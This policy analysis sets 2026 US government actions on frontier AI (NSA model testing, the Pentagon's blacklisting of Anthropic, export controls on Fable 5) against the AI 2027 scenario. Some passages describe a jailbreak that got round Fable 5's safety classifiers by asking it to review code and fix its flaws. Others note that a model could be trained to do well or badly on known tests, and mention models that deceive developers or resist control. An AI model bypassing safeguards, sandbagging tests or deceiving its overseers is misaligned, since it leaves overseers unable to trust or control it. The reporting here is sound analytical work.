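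Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly reply that the administration acted within two months of Mythos, far faster than Congress could have passed a law. Officials also needed the companies' engineers to make early access useful. These are better arguments for starting with a voluntary scheme than for keeping one. Not all the companies wanted to keep it. According to 高, Anthropic favoured compulsory tests and giving the government power to block dangerous models, OpenAI wanted Congress to set a single national standard, and Google proposed an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the government, to verify voluntary audits.

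The focus on hacking also drew criticism. The Congressional Research Service saw it as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes whether a system shares human values, to AI security. A model that could help someone make a bioweapon, or that deceived its developers, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower focus on hacking. It was the danger officials had seen, and it is easier to measure than deception because a break-in either works or fails. If Anthropic was right that Mythos's skill came from general improvements, a threshold for hacking would also catch most models that are dangerous in other ways. The harder problem is that once a model qualifies for testing, testers looking for software exploits may learn little about whether it would resist its developers' control.

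A third set of objections concerned the NSA, whose director both sets the threshold and judges which models pass it. The engineer Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently. These centres already work for the Pentagon in secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently cannot tell whether they qualify.

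The NSA was nonetheless a natural choice. Few organisations know as much about real attacks, and its staff can compare a model's methods with classified ones. Secrecy also protects the test, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on use but does not specify them. An outside assessor with security clearances could check the NSA's judgments without exposing the test, so the need for secrecy is a weak objection to Liu's proposal. It is also a weak reason to withhold the rest of the framework, which the White House did not classify.

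The exemption for open-weight models is the hardest choice to defend on security grounds, because a company cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argued that open models help defenders and keep a few companies with closed models from dominating the market. That is a good argument against banning open models, but a much weaker one against testing them before release.

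### The tests and briefings in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain volunteers a briefing in February 2027, when a few dozen officials already know what Agent-2 can do. Anthropic's leaders spoke to the White House about their model in March 2026, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials that June. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that developers would brief Washington themselves, though the real conversations began almost a year earlier. It was less accurate about the agencies involved. In the scenario, OpenBrain briefs AISI, part of the Commerce Department, alongside the Pentagon and the National Security Council, but by the time of Trump's order, Commerce had only a consulting role in the main testing scheme.

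The scenario's president also resembles Trump in May 2026, when Trump dropped the first version of the order after objections from industry. But within two weeks Trump returned with a version that had a shorter review, and his officials then held back a model that its developer wanted to release. In *AI 2027*, the government doesn't block the release of Agent-3-mini, although an outside evaluator finds that it can help amateurs make a bioweapon. The real government intervened earlier and over a different danger. On its own, though, the test in Executive Order 14409 might have missed the bioweapon danger in the scenario, because its benchmark measures hacking and not biology.

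The order would do even less about Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps inside the company to speed up its own research. The 30-day period in Trump's order leads up to a planned release to partners, so it never begins for a model that a company doesn't plan to release. OpenBrain's managers could still choose to ask the NSA for a ruling on Agent-2, or to brief officials as they do in the story.

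## AI in defence and intelligence

In *AI 2027*, a quiet Pentagon contract becomes the government's main means of controlling OpenBrain, which accepts each new term. In reality, the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies in the summer of 2025. By February 2026 it was threatening one of them, Anthropic, for refusing to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Nine months later, they were still in court.

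### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In NSM-25, Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, because he feared that rivals would otherwise overtake them. He paired this push with limits, which the White House set out in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track or target people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
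- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone;
- take humans out of the steps that are critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons;
- estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, unless the system had passed rigorous tests and trained staff oversaw it.

Other uses with serious consequences were allowed with safeguards. An agency had to weigh the risks against the benefits, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Senior officials could waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations.

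The framework left autonomous weapons mainly to an older Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so a contract that permits every lawful use of a model could allow its use in such weapons.

The Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and by February 2026 the department had filled only three of the ten jobs authorised for responsible AI work. The Government Accountability Office reported this in October 2026, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

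In June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", including the framework's list of forbidden uses. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* argued that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers. The charge of "ideological mandates" fits the framework's rules on discrimination better than its limits on nuclear decisions or untested casualty estimates.

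Trump organised the replacement, NSPM-11, around four pillars, which the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) sets out:

| Pillar | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Find missions where AI would help, remove barriers, and give staff the most advanced models without delay |
| Adaptation | Adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products are unsuitable |
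| Assurance | Make sure that systems are reliable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable or change them without approval |
| Accountability | Avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, with commanders and agency heads answerable at every level |

The last pillar still contains prohibitions, but they are much more general than Biden's. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems and to add a classified annex. Some of the old limits may therefore have returned in classified form.

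The third pillar's rule on suppliers is based on what a company is able to do, so a developer that could switch off a military system would break the rule even if it had promised never to do so. This is a problem for any model that runs on its developer's own servers. Agencies can meet the rule more easily by running a copy on computers that the government controls.

The clause on ending contracts applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars, and it extends to subcontractors. An agency head who grants an exception must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct, so a supplier cannot tell how many refusals would qualify. Trump signed the memorandum about three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. This clause and the one on disabling systems both address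 complaints that officials had made about the company.

Another clause required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year after that as AI improves. The aim was the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. Officials were rewriting the policy while the Pentagon was in court with a company that did not think its model was ready for use in autonomous weapons.

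NSPM-11 also directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships within 120 days with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The partnerships could include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet employees, running joint attack exercises and strengthening data-centre security. One stated concern was distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. In *AI 2027*, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team only after China has stolen Agent-2. Trump offered similar help without waiting for such a theft, though companies can decline it.

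### The agreements of 2025

The Pentagon's direct business with frontier labs grew quickly in the summer of 2025. In June it awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. In July it announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI, bringing the possible total to $800 million. Initial commitments were far smaller. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Pentagon set aside only about $2 million.

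OpenAI's agreement was an "other transaction", the form that AI 2027 had suggested, with little confidence, two months earlier. The scenario's contract begins in late 2026, about a year and a half later than the actual agreement. AI 2027 also expected the Pentagon to contract quietly, but it publicised the awards.

Anthropic already had a strong position in classified work. Agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security staff. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic until March 2, 2026, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

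### The dispute over terms of use

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

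In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December 4 until early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

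Two events in January 2026 made the dispute more serious. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the operation as the Venezuelan one and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI services contract, so Anthropic's two limits now conflicted with a policy for all suppliers.

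Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

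The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous, and the second that it was indispensable. These positions are in tension but not quite contradictory, because a military that depends heavily on a supplier it does not trust might reasonably try either to replace the supplier or to take away its discretion. But Hegseth had not claimed at the meeting that Claude was insecure.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with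 Anthropic.

Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, one working day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but no deal followed. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

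### What each side wanted

For the Pentagon, the main issue was who decides how the country fights. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for that decision, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. A supplier that adds its own limits takes over part of that decision without answering to voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, wrote more calmly that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

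Officials also had a practical worry about having to call Anthropic during a battle. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Officials also worried that even if Anthropic could not change a copy of Claude already running on military computers, it would train the next version and might build its own moral and policy judgments into it without telling anyone.

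Amodei argued on Anthropic's behalf that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which makes possible kinds of monitoring that legislators never considered, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve his concern. He accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

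The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is a good reason not to sign a contract with such limits, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere. The argument is a much weaker reason for formally finding that the company threatens national security, since the Pentagon could have avoided the limits by ending the contract. Ending the contract would not have resolved the worry about future versions of Claude, but that worry applies to every developer whose models the Pentagon uses. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on the claim that they could not trust Anthropic.

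### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did a group that included Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI action plan, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation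 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings went in opposite directions:

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
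| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Effect | Designation struck down | Designation remains in force |

Lin found that Hegseth had met neither the definition in section 3252 nor its procedural requirements. Congress had passed the law to protect military systems from sabotage by hostile outsiders, and the record contained no evidence that Anthropic planned any. The law also did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated business, and the government's lawyers had retreated from claiming that it did. They told Lin that a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system without breaching the section 3252 designation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

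Lin also held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen, and Hegseth's announcement attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government's explanation had also changed. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had presented evidence that it could not access a model the Pentagon had installed, he wrote only about the risk from updates. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

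At the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao read the broader 2018 law to cover risks from a supplier with good motives. They reasoned that Anthropic manipulates the product by shaping what each version of Claude will and won't do. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company had no remote kill switch, but pointed out that the Pentagon could not keep using an old model forever. He also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

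Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which the law lists with words such as "sabotage", meant something deceptive and subversive. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

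Henderson's warning shows the main weakness in the majority's reading. Every AI developer trains its models to behave in some ways and not others, so they all manipulate their products in Katsas's sense. The secretary must still decide that a particular company poses a significant risk, but the definition would do little to restrain him. Katsas had a fair point that the 2018 law is broader than section 3252, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

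The judges' disagreement about motive is harder to explain by the difference between the laws. Lin found that officials would not have taken the same measures if they had not wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found that they acted because the company had refused an essential contract term. Both accounts fit the timing, since Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. Lin's account better explains the officials' insults and their attempt to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. However, the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is narrower than those penalties and needs less explanation.

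On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and complained that it had fewer procedural rights than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The court had announced no decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

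At the start of December 2026, with the dispute ongoing, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its sales to contractors for non-military work. The Commerce Department had imposed its June export control on Anthropic's models separately, under a different law.

### OpenBrain's contract and Anthropic's

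*AI 2027* was right that the government would come to depend on a few labs. Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a betrayal but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In April, while his designation of Anthropic under the 2018 law was in force, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. The government returned to Anthropic because it had nothing comparable of its own.

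The scenario was also right that officials would use contracts to change how a lab behaves, but the actual demands were very different. OpenBrain's contract makes the company guard its models more closely, vet its staff and eventually share decisions about Agent-4, which makes the AI somewhat safer, or at least harder to steal. Hegseth used contract terms to remove the limits Claude's developer had set on military use, which would have let the military decide alone whether Claude was ready to kill without supervision.

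The contract alone gave the government little leverage. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, and the company chose to put it at risk. The supply-chain designation threatened much larger losses. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue because other customers would stay away. That is at least 20 times the contract's annual value, but Anthropic still did not change its position. In AI 2027, officials have no comparable means of pressuring OpenBrain and don't need one, because the company cooperates.

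The scenarios also left out competing suppliers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is so far ahead that the president cannot simply switch to another company. Hegseth, by contrast, told Amodei that he had many vendors to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the protections OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". In May, with Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of some uses but did not necessarily prevent the Pentagon from using other systems for them.

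The dispute was also more public than *AI 2027* assumed. In the scenario, the contract becomes more important while the public and most of Congress know little about it. In reality, Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic on social media, and the lawsuits put private emails and an internal risk memo on the public record. The courts also did more than the scenario assumed, since its note on judges described them as too slow and deferential to matter. The D.C. Circuit's ruling was deferential, but within a month Lin had stopped a presidential order from taking effect.

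These results may not carry over to more advanced AI, mainly because of OpenBrain's lead over its rivals. In February 2026, the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic because rivals offered models nearly as good. Two months later, Anthropic had a model that no rival could match at hacking, and officials were asking for access to it. A company with Agent-2 would have much more bargaining power, so the Pentagon might have to accept its terms or carry out Hegseth's other threat and compel it to deliver.

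## Federal orders to restrict a model

On June 12, 2026, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the Commerce Department's action the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models.

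### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They are versions of the same system, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. When they block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still get nothing dangerous.

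Officials had weeks to inspect these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had attacked them for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. The company expected someone to find one eventually, and thought that no developer could prevent narrower bypasses.

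Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. S&P Global (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the safeguards to the White House.

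Accounts differ on what the administration asked of Anthropic and when. In Axios' *Scoop*, an official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Sacks, the former AI czar, described a later request. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote that officials learned of the bypass and asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. There may have been two requests, or the official may have been speaking loosely about a model already on sale. The difference matters for judging Anthropic, because declining to delay a tested model is easier to defend than keeping it on sale after a specific warning. Anthropic did not mention either kind of request in its June 12 statement.

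Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

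Officials gave three reasons for the restriction. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Sacks stressed the bypass, which he said made a cyber weapon operable. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could repair a safeguard but could do little to strengthen the government's defences.

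### How access returned

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the main officials in the talks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Anthropic sent senior staff, including co-founder Tom Brown, who met Lutnick. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

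On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

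Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1.

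Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The cost was that Fable 5 refused more harmless coding requests. The company also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
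- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in writing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with federal testers for nearly two years. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it.

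The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. In those tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but they were specific enough for Amazon and the government to check. The company also said that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

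Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member asked about Jassy, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. His account is compatible with Anthropic's if officials thought the safeguards were strong but the model was too dangerous to risk any failure. But then a classifier aimed at one technique would not have solved the problem, and it is hard to explain why officials lifted the controls so soon unless they had mainly wanted time to protect their own systems.

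### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces under a 2018 statute, cover goods and also "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco opens a file of controlled source code, the law treats her employer as having exported it to Canada. The rule does not apply to releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

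BIS can impose a licence requirement by publishing a rule or by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. The letter privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and it takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick sent Anthropic the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreigner in the world. The company could have applied for individual licences, but this would not have been practical for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

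Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

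The military intelligence regulation had some factual support, since a model that writes working exploits would plainly interest foreign spies. But the regulation covers a limited set of countries, and Lutnick's letter also cut off users in Britain and Canada. The House members believed that the statute's emerging technology provision required public notice and consultation between agencies. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licences. That answer fits the military intelligence regulation better than the emerging technology provision.

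It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on servers under the control of the company and its cloud partners. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model itself. Lawyers considered three things that Commerce might be treating as the export:

| Possible export | Argument for controlling it | Difficulty |
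|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself, and anyone who has them can run the model | Customers never receive them, so the control would reach only foreign employees |
| Particular answers | An answer could contain information needed to build a controlled hacking tool | Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers |
| Access to the running model | A rival could train a copy on a large number of answers | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service and not an export |

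Commerce Department precedents are strong evidence against treating access as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that letting foreigners use cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

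*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, supports the same conclusion by comparing models with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. By analogy, the paper argues, a model's answers should not all count as exports just because someone might use them to copy the model. This is a good argument, but it assumes that copying a model is about as laborious as reconstructing source code. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories use its models' answers to extract their abilities.

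Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He called its legal framework "facially plausible", in contrast to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. But he thought a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if the company's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

Commerce's legal case was therefore strongest for the part of the control that did least for public safety. The department could probably restrict foreign employees who handled the weights, though some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguard. Its authority to cut off customers, the main effect of the letter, was much more doubtful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later,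 which ended the harm the company alleged.

### The request to pause cryptography research

By the end of the year, officials were trying to restrict research that had not produced a public model. From the summer onward, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

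On December 3, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that article and an earlier one from *The Information*. The earlier article reported that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Neither article establishes whether he was responding to the NSA.

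VandeHei also reported a request to pause but attributed it to the Trump administration as a whole, and could not tell whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work from laboratories that handle their own security. The NSA then disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Someone in the administration probably did make a request, since two news organisations described one. But both relied on unnamed sources, and the NSA's objection leaves real doubt about who asked and in what terms.

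Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a request, or announce a pause, in their joint statement of December 5, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it on what to disclose and when. They took several steps of their own:

- They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.
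- They tightened security around their most capable models.
- They began adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.
- They brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, to the first half of 2027.

They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This reads as an argument against a general pause, but the companies could have held that view and still moved the work to a small team.

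No report describes a legal order behind the request. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, relied instead on the accord that the companies had signed in September. In a statement quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), he said they must act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the accord. After Commerce's June letter, the government may not have needed to make threats, though the companies also had their own reasons to be careful. If their discoveries leaked, they would have to replace their own encryption.

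VandeHei's most important claim, about the months between June and December, is that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He did not name the models or explain what rejection meant. If he is right, the restrictions on Fable 5 were unusual because the public found out about them.

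### Contract terms and export controls

In *AI 2027*, Agent-2's hacking skills are close to those Anthropic described in Mythos 5, and the president responds only by adding security terms to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. By contrast, the Trump administration's letter led Anthropic to cut off every customer within hours.

The scenario's officials want to stop China from stealing an unreleased model, whereas the real officials feared what customers would do with Fable 5, because Anthropic had already put it on sale. These risks call for different measures, since halting sales doesn't prevent theft and guarding a data centre better doesn't prevent misuse by customers. The December request fits the scenario better because it concerned secret work inside the laboratories and the danger of Chinese theft.

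A contract was also less useful to officials in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon was already removing the company's products and could hardly ask for extra terms. OpenAI had a better relationship with the Pentagon. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 without a formal order.

*AI 2027* anticipated the effect on foreign staff. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines some of them under its new contract terms. Lutnick barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models overnight, then exempted them from the ban on Mythos 5 two weeks later. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, several of the company's best-known researchers were born abroad, though Reuters could not determine their citizenship.

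That part of the letter suggests a power the scenario's president does not use, which is an export control on Agent-2 itself. Such a control could remove foreign researchers from the project immediately, even if OpenBrain never released the model. It would slow the company down, at least for a time, and would have a stronger legal basis than the ban on customers.

### Early intervention or improvisation

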